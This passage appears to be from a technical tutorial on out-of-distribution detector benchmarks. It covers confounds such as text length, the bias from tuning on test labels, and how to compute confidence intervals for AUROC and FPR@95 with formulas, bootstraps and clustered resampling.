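Most of this evidence comes from one small language model with 200 test texts per class, so the exact figures could change. The effect of length on attention should apply to other models too, because it follows from the mathematics and Saghir found strong correlations between length and attention features in five model families.

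### How far can matching go?

Matching on length discards 120 of the 200 texts in the two-bin example. The remaining 80 are unrepresentative, because half of them are long ID texts or short OOD texts, which made up only a fifth of the original 200. If the ID and OOD lengths hardly overlap, matching leaves almost no texts. Length may also be a useful signal in deployment if jailbreak prompts continue to be long. In that case, token count is a fair baseline, and the benchmark should include it so that readers can see how much a more complicated detector adds.

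A designer can only match variables that somebody has thought of and measured. A designer can instead construct OOD items that differ from ID items in one known respect. Lu and Yan did both for graphs. On six UB-GOLD datasets, matching normal and anomalous graphs by their numbers of nodes and edges lowered the average AUROC of eight detectors from 61.1 to 53.8. They then altered the rings of ordinary molecules in three ways, keeping the numbers of atoms and bonds the same. Of the 24 combinations of detector and alteration, 18 had an AUROC of 60 or less. When the same kinds of alteration also made the molecule larger, only three did.

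A simple method that counts small substructures in each graph could still tell apart the molecules with unchanged size, scoring above 86 on every alteration. A check like this is worth adding to any matched test, because otherwise a low score could mean that matching removed every detectable difference.

### Settings chosen on test labels

Most detectors have settings that developers must choose, such as the k in kNN, and if a detector involves training a network, they must also choose when to stop training. Developers can make their detector look better by trying many options and reporting the one with the highest test AUROC. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers chose settings on the test data in several well-known papers, including the one that introduced the Mahalanobis detector. A hospital could not choose settings this way, because it has no labelled examples of the strange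 images it will receive next year.

OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate validation data. For CIFAR-10, it uses 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that do not appear in the OOD test sets. This prevents developers from tuning on the test classes, but the near-OOD test still includes the remaining Tiny ImageNet classes, so settings that suit the style of Tiny ImageNet may have an advantage there. The ImageNet-1K benchmark has the same weakness because its OOD validation images come from OpenImage-O, one of its far-OOD test sets.

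The highest of several measured scores tends to overstate true performance, even when all the options are equally good. Suppose we save 50 checkpoints, or snapshots of a detector's network, during training. Each has a true AUROC of 70%, and each measured AUROC has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 50 such errors averages 2.25 standard deviations, or 4.5 points, so the top measured AUROC will be about 74.5% on average. Real checkpoints from one training run share much of their error, which makes the inflation smaller.

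Lu and Yan measured the effect on UB-GOLD. The benchmark's paper says that its authors tuned settings on test AUROC and calls the results upper bounds. It does not mention that the shared code also keeps whichever checkpoint has the highest test AUROC. Lu and Yan trained twelve detectors on nine datasets and compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint from the same training run. Over all twelve, the test-label rule scored 5.12 points higher than the last checkpoint, and every detector gained at least 2 points on average. The four leading detectors had these AUROCs:

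| Detector | Best on test labels | Last checkpoint | Best on held-out normal graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVTGAD | 76.1 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| SIGNET | 74.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| GOOD-D | 72.3 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| OCGTL | 72.1 | 68.7 | 68.8 |

CVTGAD leads SIGNET by 1.4 points when selection uses test labels, but trails it by 0.5 when selection uses only normal graphs. GOOD-D and OCGTL also swap places. These gaps are small, so it is safer to conclude that the test labels created CVTGAD's apparent lead than that SIGNET is better.

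The effect was larger in the experiment most like OOD detection, where the anomalies came from a different dataset. In that experiment, the test-label rule beat the last checkpoint by 9.84 points on average.

Some of the gain comes from finding checkpoints that really are better, and some comes from chance errors in the scores. To separate the two, Lu and Yan repeatedly split the test graphs of eight datasets in half, chose a checkpoint on one half and scored it on the other. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 2.86 points. Choosing and scoring on the same half gave a gain of 6.50 points, so 3.64 points, or a little over half, came from reusing the graphs. The other 2.86 points are a real improvement, but a user would need labelled anomalies to obtain it this way.

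Lu and Yan inspected 14 other code bases and found that eight used test labels to choose checkpoints or settings. This is most misleading when only one side of a comparison does it. UB-GOLD's detectors scored 5.66 points higher with settings and checkpoints chosen on the test set than with default settings and checkpoints chosen on normal graphs. A new detector that is no better than the old ones could appear to beat them by more than five points if only the new one were tuned on the test set.

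A developer can avoid tuning on the OOD test data by fixing the settings in advance, using the last checkpoint, or choosing on held-out ID data. If labelled OOD examples will be available in practice, the developer can tune on some of them and keep others for the final test. Every detector should get the same tuning data and number of tuning attempts.

### Why a confidence interval does not reveal these faults

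All four faults cause bias, but a confidence interval accounts only for noise. With memos in the fit set, for example, adding documents would narrow the interval around 0.326. New samples of jailbreak prompts would still be longer than normal prompts. A narrow interval may even make a biased result more convincing. The memo leak was noticed only because a score below chance looked absurd, and a fault that raises an AUROC to 0.87 gives nobody a reason to investigate.

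When a developer chooses a checkpoint using test labels, a larger test set does reduce the part of the bias that comes from lucky errors in the scores. With four times as many items, the errors in the 50 checkpoints' scores would be half as large, and the winner's score would be inflated by about 2.25 points instead of 4.5. But the usual interval is calculated as if the developer had picked the winning checkpoint before seeing any results. For the original test set, that interval would run from about 70.6% to 78.4%, which excludes the true value of 70%.

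A confidence interval can help measure the effect of a fault once someone has run the test both with and without it. Lu and Yan report a 5.12-point gain from using test labels, with a 95% interval of 3.97 to 6.24 calculated by resampling the nine datasets. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which datasets they used. An interval around a single detector's score could not have shown this.

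## How is a confidence interval computed for one detector?

The simplest confidence intervals assume that the trained detector is fixed and that the test items are drawn independently, ID items from one population and OOD items from another. These intervals leave out the variation from retraining the network, and they will usually be too narrow if the items come in groups, such as ten X-rays per patient.

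Most of these intervals start from a standard error, which is the standard deviation of a result over repeated test sets of the same size. If the results follow a roughly normal distribution, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

### Two standard errors for AUROC

AUROC is an average over all pairs of one ID and one OOD item, but those pairs are not independent. An OOD item with an unusually low score loses many pairs at once. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, accounted for this in a formula for radiologists' ratings of normal and abnormal scans. With $n$ ID items, $m$ OOD items and an AUROC of $A$, it is

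$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{nm}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random OOD items both score above one random ID item, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random OOD item scores above two random ID items. Both would equal $A^2$ if pairs that share an item were independent.

One can count $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ directly from the scores. Hanley and McNeil also offered a shortcut that needs only the AUROC. If both sets of scores follow exponential distributions, then

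$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A} \qquad\qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

They tried normal and gamma distributions too, and the standard error hardly changed.

For an AUROC of 0.90 with 200 ID and 200 OOD items, $Q_1$ = 0.8182, $Q_2$ = 0.8526 and $A^2$ = 0.81. The three terms of the numerator are 0.09, 1.63 and 8.48, and they sum to 10.20. Dividing by 40,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.016, so the interval runs from about 0.87 to 0.93. Treating the 40,000 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.0015, less than a tenth of the correct value. Halving the standard error requires about four times as many items of both kinds.

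The exponential shortcut is riskier when the test sets differ in size, because it implies that OOD scores spread more widely than ID scores. Under that assumption, raising the number of OOD items from 200 to 10,000 cuts the standard error to 0.007, while the same increase in ID items cuts it only to 0.015. If ID scores were more widely spread instead, adding ID items would reduce the standard error more than adding OOD items.

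DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, assumed no particular shape. Their method is best known for comparing detectors, but it also gives a standard error for a single one. For each OOD item, compute the share $v$ of ID items that it outscores. For each ID item, compute the share $w$ of OOD items that outscore it. Ties count half in both cases, and the average of either list is the AUROC. If $S_v^2$ and $S_w^2$ are the sample variances of the two lists, then

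$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{S_v^2}{m} + \frac{S_w^2}{n}}$$

Detector A from the earlier example had twenty ID images with scores from 1 to 20, and five OOD images with scores of 12, 18.5, 25, 30 and 40. The OOD images outscore shares of 0.575, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1 of the ID images, which have a variance of 0.0339. The corresponding variance for the ID images is 0.0184. The standard error is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0339}{5} + \frac{0.0184}{20}} = 0.088$$

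Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from having only five OOD images. The 95% interval around the AUROC of 0.895 runs from 0.72 to 1.07, even though an AUROC cannot exceed 1.

A common remedy is to compute the interval for the logit of the AUROC, $\ln\frac{A}{1-A}$, and convert its ends back to AUROC values. The standard error of the logit is the AUROC's standard error divided by $A(1-A)$. For detector A, this gives an interval of 0.58 to 0.98. In simulations for *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022), 95% intervals computed with DeLong's standard error and a logit transformation contained the true AUROC close to 95% of the time, even with only 63 items in total. Detector A was tested on only 25 items, so its interval is still a rough guide.

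The same work can be used to choose the size of a test set. Suppose a detector's true AUROC is 0.90 and its developer wants an 80% chance that the lower end of the interval will be above 0.85. Under the formula, the test set needs 412 items, half of them OOD.

### FPR@95 with a fixed threshold

FPR@95 is the share of OOD items that the detector accepts, so its standard error is simpler if we treat the threshold as known. Let $Z$ be 1 if the detector accepts a random OOD item and 0 if it does not, and let $p$ be the probability of acceptance. Since $Z^2 = Z$, the variance of $Z$ is $p - p^2$. The variance of an average over $m$ independent items is $m$ times smaller, so

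$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

An FPR@95 of 65.0% on the 655 images of *Fi-ImageNet-1k* has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 61% to 69%. This interval is slightly optimistic because 65.0% is the result of the best of 21 detectors on those same images.

Its creators checked whether 655 images were enough by drawing 1,000 random subsets of that size from each of 14 other OOD datasets. They repeated this for eight classifiers, keeping the ID images, threshold and detector fixed. In all 112 combinations, the average FPR@95 over the subsets was within 0.13 points of the full dataset's value. With the classifier behind the 65.0% figure, the standard deviation between subsets ranged from 0.43 points on an easy plant dataset to 1.89 points on the hardest dataset.

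Those standard deviations match the formula after a correction for drawing from a limited pool. ImageNet-O, for example, has only 2,000 images, so each subset of 655 contains about a third of them and the subsets overlap. At its FPR@95 of 18%, the formula gives 1.50 points. Multiplying by $\sqrt{(2000-655)/(2000-1)}$ = 0.82 gives 1.23, which matches the standard deviation across the subsets.

The check confirms that a small test set makes FPR@95 noisier but not systematically higher. This result was almost guaranteed, because random subsets of a fixed dataset satisfy the formula's assumptions by design. The check does not test whether the original 655 images behave like independent draws from a wider population of OOD images.

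The subsets also preserved most of the full dataset's ranking of the 21 detectors, with average Spearman correlations of at least 0.95. They may still not separate the best detectors, since the top two for each classifier are less than three points apart on the full *Fi-ImageNet-1k*.

The formula is inaccurate when the rate is close to 0 or 1. If a detector accepts none of 50 OOD images, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. An exact binomial interval instead contains the values of $p$ that make the observed count reasonably likely. Here it runs from 0% to 7.1%, because at $p$ = 7.1% the chance of accepting none of the 50 is 2.5%.

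### The threshold is also an estimate

A threshold that accepts 95% of the ID test items will accept somewhat more or less than 95% of the whole ID population. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, drew attention to this in OOD benchmarks, using a known result about how much the rate varies. If the scores have no ties, the share of the ID population that the threshold wrongly flags follows the distribution

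$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor 0.05\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

whatever the detector. With 200 ID items, $\ell$ is 10, and a Beta(10, 191) distribution has a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The true acceptance rate will therefore usually be somewhere between 92% and 98%.

Novello and colleagues tested the result by dividing about 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 sets of 10,000. They used each set to choose a threshold meant to flag 10% of ID images, then measured the percentage it actually flagged among all the other photographs. The 53 percentages varied almost exactly as the formula predicts.

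An error in the threshold matters most where OOD scores are crowded around it. Let $r$ be the number of extra percentage points of OOD items that the detector accepts when the threshold moves far enough to accept one more point of ID items. Then, approximately,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m} + r^2\,\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{n}}$$

Suppose ID and OOD scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the AUROC is 0.90. The true FPR@95 is then 43%, and $r$ is 3.8. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

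| ID items | OOD items | From the OOD items | From the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

With 200 ID and 200 OOD images, the binomial formula gives only about half of the true standard error of FPR@95. The 95% interval for FPR@95 is about 27 points wide, compared with only 6 points for the same detector's AUROC. Adding OOD images barely narrows the FPR@95 interval, because the noise comes mainly from the ten or so ID images with the highest scores.

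*Fi-ImageNet-1k* avoids this problem by using 48,365 ID images, enough to estimate the acceptance rate to within about 0.1 points. Even if $r$ were 4, the standard error would only rise from 1.86 to 1.90 points. The binomial formula is adequate for this benchmark, but not for a medical benchmark with a few hundred ID scans.

Someone certifying a detector may care only about the risk that its published score overstates its performance. For this case, Novello and colleagues propose corrected versions of AUROC and the false-alarm rate that, with a probability chosen in advance, do not overstate performance.

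Such guarantees can be much weaker than a detector's typical behaviour. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, prove a limit on how far their detector's false-alarm rate can exceed its target when they set the threshold on separate ID images. With 5,000 of these images and a target of 5%, the proof guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 20%. In their test on CIFAR-10, the actual rates stayed close to the targets.

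### The stratified bootstrap

The bootstrap handles AUROC and FPR@95 in the same way and needs no formula for either. It treats the test scores as a stand-in for the population and imitates the collection of new test sets by drawing from them. The stratified version draws ID and OOD items separately, so their numbers stay the same:

1. Draw $n$ scores at random from the $n$ ID test scores, with replacement.
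2. Draw $m$ scores from the $m$ OOD test scores in the same way.
3. Find the threshold that accepts 95% of the redrawn ID scores.
4. Compute AUROC and FPR@95 from the redrawn scores.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times, typically 10,000.
6. For each metric, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the interval.

Each redraw leaves out about 37% of the items and includes others two or more times. The redraws use saved scores, so the detector does not have to run again. Step 3 is easy to overlook. If a program keeps the original threshold, its interval for FPR@95 omits the threshold's uncertainty, as the binomial formula does.

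Bomatter and colleagues used this method with 10,000 resamples. Their detector uses a generative model to convert an image into what should look like random noise, and flags the image if the result has a pattern. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as ID data and 26,032 photographs of house numbers as OOD data, its AUROC was 0.946, with an interval of 0.943 to 0.949. Hanley and McNeil's shortcut gives a slightly narrower interval of 0.944 to 0.948. It would give 0.943 to 0.949 if the ID scores were more widely spread than the OOD scores, so its assumption about which scores are more spread out probably explains the difference.

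*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) also used 10,000 stratified resamples, but with only 60 items. These were mathematics problems, 30 that a language model had been trained on and 30 that it had not, and the task was to tell the two groups apart, which is not OOD detection. One method had an AUROC of 0.704, with an interval of 0.546 to 0.849.

Gwak and colleagues also reported the share of seen problems that a method catches at a threshold that flags 5% of the unseen ones. If we treat the unseen problems as ID and the seen ones as OOD, this share is one minus FPR@95. For one combination of methods, it was 0.231, with an interval of 0.000 to 0.920, so the combination might catch none of the seen problems or nearly all of them. They warn against drawing conclusions from small differences on this metric.

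The interval is so wide because 5% of the 30 unseen problems is 1.5, so one or two problems determine the threshold. A redraw leaves out a given problem 36% of the time and includes it at least twice 26% of the time. When a redraw omits or repeats one of the highest-scoring unseen problems, the threshold jumps, and the share of seen problems caught can jump too.

### Percentile and BCa intervals

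The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles from step 6 form a percentile interval, which works well when the redrawn results spread evenly around the original estimate. High AUROCs spread unevenly because they can fall much further than they can rise. In Hanley and McNeil's simulations, the estimated AUROCs had a longer tail towards 0.5, and the skew grew as the true value approached 1.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval uses the same redrawn results but reads off different percentiles. It needs two numbers. The bias correction $z_0$ depends on the share of redrawn results that fall below the original estimate, and is zero if that share is half. The acceleration $a$ describes how the standard error changes with the true value, and programs usually estimate it by leaving out one item at a time. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, each end of the interval is at the percentile

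$$\Phi\!\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 + z}{1 - a\,(z_0 + z)}\right)$$

with $z$ = −1.96 for the lower end and $z$ = 1.96 for the upper end. When $z_0$ and $a$ are both zero, this reduces to the percentile interval.

If 46% of the redrawn AUROCs fall below the estimate, $z_0$ is −0.10. If $a$ is −0.05, the BCa interval runs from the 0.8th to the 94.5th percentile, so both ends move down. This is the right direction for a high AUROC, because a very high score is more likely to come from a test set that happened to be easy than from one that happened to be hard.

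For AUROCs around 0.95 with modest test sets, BCa is usually the better choice. With thousands of items, the two intervals are nearly the same. BCa is less dependable for FPR@95, because leaving out one ID item either moves the threshold to the next score or leaves it unchanged, which gives a poor estimate of $a$. Adding ID items improves the FPR@95 interval more than using a more sophisticated method does.

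### When does the bootstrap fail?

If every OOD item in the test sets scores above every ID item, every redraw also has an AUROC of 1. The percentile interval then runs from 1 to 1 and DeLong's standard error is zero, even though the detector may not be perfect. BCa cannot correct the interval because $z_0$ is infinite.

An exact binomial interval still works. If a detector perfectly separates 30 ID items from 30 OOD items, the items can be matched at random into 30 pairs, each with one ID item and one OOD item, so that no two pairs share an item. Each pair is an independent trial that the detector gets right with a probability equal to its true AUROC. A detector with an AUROC of 0.884 would get all 30 right 2.5% of the time, so the 95% interval is 0.884 to 1.

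Hanley and McNeil give a rule of thumb for scores just short of perfect. They calculate how many independent pairs would give the same standard error, $A(1-A)/\text{SE}^2$, and advise against a symmetric interval if fewer than five of those pairs are expected to be wrongly ordered. The example with 200 items of each kind is equivalent to 353 independent pairs, of which 35 would be wrongly ordered, so its symmetric interval of 0.87 to 0.93 is fine. Detector A's 25 images are equivalent to only about 12 pairs, with between one and two wrongly ordered, which is too few for a symmetric interval.

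The bootstrap interval for FPR@95 can fail in a similar way at any AUROC, because FPR@95 depends on the upper tail of the ID scores and the bootstrap can only redraw scores in the test set. If one chest X-ray in fifty has a pacemaker that raises its score, a sample of 30 will include no such X-rays more than half the time. The redraws will then include none either, and the interval will be too narrow.

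### What does the interval mean?

If we repeatedly drew new test sets from the same populations and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The true value is the score this trained detector would get on unlimited ID and OOD items of the same kinds. Any one interval either contains it or does not. The next measurement would fall outside a given interval more than 5% of the time, because it would have sampling noise of its own.

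In a simulation, the researcher knows the true value and can count how many intervals contain it. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis in the Presence of an Imperfect Reference* (2026) applies this check to percentile bootstrap intervals for a medical problem where some of the reference diagnoses may be wrong. The intervals generally contained the true AUROC about as often as they should when the statistical model suited the data, but noticeably less often in one setting where it did not.

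The interval also applies only to the chosen OOD data and the way the researchers prepared them. The detector that scored 0.946 on house numbers scored 0.671 on photographs of celebrities, far outside the interval for house numbers. Bomatter and colleagues also describe an earlier detector tested with CIFAR-10 as ID data and celebrity photographs as OOD data. Its AUROC was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to match the photographs, and 0.502 when they shrank the photographs instead. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images blurred them, which made them easy to distinguish from the photographs.

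Running more resamples makes the ends of the interval more repeatable but adds no information about the detector. With 1,000 resamples, the reported 2.5th percentile is typically within half a percentile point of the right position, and with 10,000 it is within about 0.16. After that, the ends hardly move. Both 2026 papers used 10,000 resamples, but the AUROC interval from 60 items was 0.303 wide and the one from 36,032 images was 0.006 wide. Gwak and colleagues, who had the 60 items, would need about 6,000 problems to make their interval ten times narrower.

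## What should be resampled when test items come in groups?

A contiguous split keeps near-copies of the test items out of the fit set, but the test set can still contain near-copies of its own items. Suppose an engineer holds out 20 regions of a sensor recording, each with 50 windows. Each of the 1,000 test windows then has up to 49 near-copies in its own region. A bootstrap that redraws single windows treats all 1,000 as independent, so its interval is too narrow.

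Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, with an OOD detector for simulated sensor data from a space launcher. They set the threshold to flag at most 1% of ID windows, but this guarantee requires independent windows, and theirs came from continuous runs. The false alarms were clustered in a few runs. If one flagged window was enough to flag a run, the detector flagged 9 of the 60 runs with one known type of fault and no other ID runs. To avoid flagging any ID run, they would have had to require at least 2,107 flagged windows per run, so at least one run must have contained more than 2,000 false alarms. They reported their final results per run.

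### How much information do grouped items carry?

For an average, the loss of information has a simple formula. Take $n$ items in equal groups of $m$, where each item has variance $\sigma^2$, two items in the same group have correlation $r$, and items in different groups are independent. The variance of the average is the sum of all the covariances between items, divided by $n^2$. Each item contributes $\sigma^2$ for itself and $r\sigma^2$ for each of the $m-1$ others in its group, so

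$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{n\,[\sigma^2 + (m-1)\,r\sigma^2]}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\,r]$$

If the items were independent, the variance of the mean would be $\sigma^2/n$. Grouping multiplies this by $1+(m-1)r$, the design effect, and dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 1,000 windows in groups of 50 and $r$ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the effective sample size is about 64. A correct interval is $\sqrt{15.7}$ = 3.96 times as wide as the item-level one, and the nominal 95% item-level interval would contain the true value only about 38% of the time.

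Adding windows to the same 20 regions hardly increases the effective sample size. Going from 50 to 500 windows per region raises it only from 64 to 66, and it can never exceed the number of regions divided by $r$, which is 67. Adding 20 more regions of 50 windows each would double it from 64 to 127.

Economists call this factor the Moulton factor. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, that very small correlations within groups can cause large errors when the groups are large. With 1,000 items per group, a correlation of 0.01 gives a design effect of 11.

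The formula is only a guide for AUROC, for two reasons:

- AUROC depends on where each ID item ranks among the OOD items, so the relevant correlation is between those ranks. If a detector scores two whole regions below every OOD item, the difference between the regions has no effect on AUROC.
- The ID and OOD items have different groups and therefore different design effects. If most of the uncertainty comes from the OOD items, grouping among the ID items matters little.

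FPR@95 can be more sensitive to grouping because its threshold depends on the highest 5% of ID scores. With 20 equal regions, each region holds 5% of the windows, so one unusual region could determine the threshold.

### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error measures the correlation from the data instead of assuming a value for $r$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language-model tests that ask several questions about the same passage. If $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s score and the overall average, then

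$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \Big(\sum_{i \in g} d_i\Big)^2}$$

To compute the standard error, we add up the items' differences from the average within each group, square each group's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by $n$. If a group's items tend to be all above or all below average, their differences add up to a large total and the standard error grows. If the items in a group are unrelated, their differences partly cancel, and the result is close to the item-level standard error.

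The method comes from the social sciences, where researchers often sample people in classrooms, villages or firms. It allows any pattern of correlation within a group but assumes that different groups are independent. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, economists were slow to accept that such data are rarely independent, and clustered standard errors became routine only over the past 25 years.

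Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The last column shows the correlation that the design-effect formula implies, treating the groups as equal in size:

| Test | Items per group | Item-level SE | Clustered SE | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, questions about a passage | 16 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.54 |
| MGSM, one question in several languages | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.28 |
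| RACE-H, questions about a passage | 3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

Accounting for grouping triples the standard error on DROP but adds only about a tenth on RACE-H. Both benchmarks test reading comprehension, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance, even for similar tasks.

Suppose an OOD test set has five scans of 20 slices each, and at a fixed threshold the detector accepts 20, 14, 6, 0 and 0 slices. The FPR@95 is 40%, or 8 slices per scan, so the group totals (accepted slices minus 8) are 12, 6, −2, −8 and −8. Their squares sum to 312, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{312}/100$ = 17.7 percentage points, compared with 4.9 points from the item-level formula. The 95% interval therefore runs from 5% to 75%, rather than from 30% to 50%.

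The same idea extends DeLong's method to grouped data. If $A$ is the AUROC, and $w_i$ and $v_j$ are DeLong's shares for ID item $i$ and OOD item $j$, then

$$\text{SE}^2 = \sum_g \left[\frac{1}{n_{\text{ID}}}\sum_{i \in g}(w_i - A) + \frac{1}{n_{\text{OOD}}}\sum_{j \in g}(v_j - A)\right]^2$$

where the first inner sum covers the ID items in group $g$ and the second covers its OOD items. In most benchmarks each group contains only one kind, and the other sum is zero. If healthy tissue and tumours come from the same patients, both sums matter. A patient whose scans all have high scores makes the ID items look worse and the OOD items look better, and the two effects partly cancel.

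### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap works like the item-level bootstrap but redraws whole groups:

1. Assign every ID test item to its region and every OOD test item to its source.
2. If there are $G$ ID regions, draw $G$ of them at random with replacement. Keep every item in each drawn region, and include the items twice if the region comes up twice.
3. Draw the OOD sources separately in the same way.
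4. Compute AUROC and FPR@95 from the redrawn items, with a new threshold each time.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and take percentiles, as in the item-level bootstrap.

If the same patients supply both ID and OOD items, steps 2 and 3 become a single draw of patients, and each drawn patient contributes items of both kinds. Drawing ID and OOD items separately would ignore the dependence between items from the same patient.

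Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, resampled patients when measuring how well a model detects abnormalities in CT scans. One of their test sets contained 2,489 scans from 973 patients, and each of their 1,000 resamples kept every scan of each patient drawn.

*RipBench* (Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for finding dangerous currents in beach videos, resampled 71 test videos instead of the 9,559 frames cut from them, since one video's frames are so alike that a model often gets nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. On one video, 14 of 20 classifiers labelled all 150 frames correctly, while several models that had to locate the current failed on every frame. Resampling by video gave the best classifier an interval of 0.85 to 0.97 around its score of 0.933, on a scale from 0 to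 1. If the 9,559 frames were independent, the interval for its accuracy of 93.5% would extend only half a percentage point either side.

The correction is smaller when groups are small or the items within them are only loosely related. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared research proposals that four language models wrote for 200 sets of papers. Each set gave six comparisons between models, for 1,200 in all. Resampling whole sets instead of single comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, a design effect of 1.2 to 1.6. The ranking of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

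None of these three studies tested OOD detectors, but the reason for resampling groups applies to any test metric.

### Which groups should the bootstrap redraw?

Groups often sit inside larger groups, such as X-rays within patients and patients within hospitals. Resampling patients gives an interval for new patients at the same hospitals. A claim about new hospitals requires resampling hospitals, even if there are only a few. *RipBench* does not yet record which beach each video shows. If several videos come from one beach, its intervals may be too narrow for a claim about new beaches.

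Economists check their choice of groups with a placebo test, which MacKinnon and colleagues trace to a 2004 paper by Bertrand and colleagues. A researcher invents a law, assigns it to random US states, and tests for an effect on earnings there. A sound test at the 5% level should find an effect about 5% of the time, but tests that ignored the grouping by state found one far more often.

An OOD benchmark can use the same method to check its resampling unit. The evaluator labels a random half of the held-out ID regions "OOD", computes the AUROC and its 95% interval, and repeats this with other random halves. The AUROC averages 0.5 because the two halves come from the same data, so about 95% of the intervals should contain 0.5. If far fewer do, the resampling unit is too small. The test needs a reasonable number of regions, and it checks only how the ID data are resampled.

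Some items belong to two overlapping sets of groups. In the mine recordings, windows could share a phone, a person or both. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a two-way method for such cases. It adds the variance from grouping by phone to the variance from grouping by person, then subtracts the variance from grouping by each combination of phone and person, because the first two both include it. The theory for this method is less settled than for one set of groups.

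### One long series

A single long recording has no natural groups. The moving-block bootstrap redraws stretches of it instead:

1. Choose a block length of $b$ windows, several times longer than the time over which windows resemble each other.
2. List every run of $b$ consecutive windows. A series of $n$ windows has $n-b+1$ of these overlapping blocks.
3. Draw about $n/b$ blocks at random with replacement and join them into a new series of the original length.
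4. Recompute the metric, repeat, and take percentiles as before.

For AUROC, the ID and OOD series each need their own blocks.

Blocks preserve the correlation inside them but break it where they join, so short blocks give intervals that are too narrow. Suppose a recording has one item per second, and the scores have the same autocorrelation as in the earlier example, $0.9^h$ after $h$ seconds. The design effect for the average of a long series is

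$$1 + 2\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}\rho(h) = 1 + 2\times\frac{0.9}{1-0.9} = 19$$

An hour of such data has 3,600 items but an effective sample size of only about 190. The correlation has almost vanished after 30 seconds, but blocks of that length would still make the interval about 16% too narrow. Five-minute blocks would reduce the error from the joins between blocks to about 2%. However, an hour contains only 12 separate five-minute blocks, so the estimated width would itself be unreliable, and the best remedy is a longer recording.

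The interval applies only to other times on the same machine under similar conditions, however long the recording is. A claim about other machines requires recordings from several machines.

### Do the intervals contain the true value?

We can check this with simulations. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, invented a simple version of American football in which the ball moves one step left or right at random on each play. This let them calculate each team's true chance of winning from any position. They then trained a model to estimate that chance from 4,101 simulated games of 56 plays each. All the plays in a game share one final result, so each game is a group.

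For each kind of bootstrap, they refitted the model to 101 resampled datasets and checked how often its 90% intervals contained the true chance of winning:

| What the bootstrap redrew | Intervals containing the true value | Average width, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Single plays | 60% | 2.7 |
| Whole games | 71% | 3.6 |
| Whole games, then plays within each | 76% | 4.2 |

Resampling games helped but was not enough, and with 4,101 games, having too few groups cannot be the reason. Brill and colleagues suggest that resampling covers too little of the possible data because it only reuses existing observations. The model's estimates were also biased, and a bootstrap interval around a biased estimate can miss the true value even if its width reflects the noise correctly.

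They reached 90% only by redrawing about a third as many games as the original data contained, which widened the intervals to 6.3 points. They could find the right fraction only because they knew the true probabilities.

In the simulation, the bootstrap refitted a model each time, and the intervals were for that model's predictions. A bootstrap of test scores leaves the detector unchanged, so these figures do not show how a cluster bootstrap will perform for a detector's AUROC. They are more relevant to someone who redraws the fit set and refits the detector.

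Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated a language model's accuracy on small sets of grouped questions. Intervals from clustered standard errors contained the true accuracy less often than their stated confidence level. The only method that worked at every sample size was a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate and estimates from the data how much those rates vary. This method had an advantage because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model, but it still generally did at least as well as the standard methods when they changed how the true accuracies were distributed.

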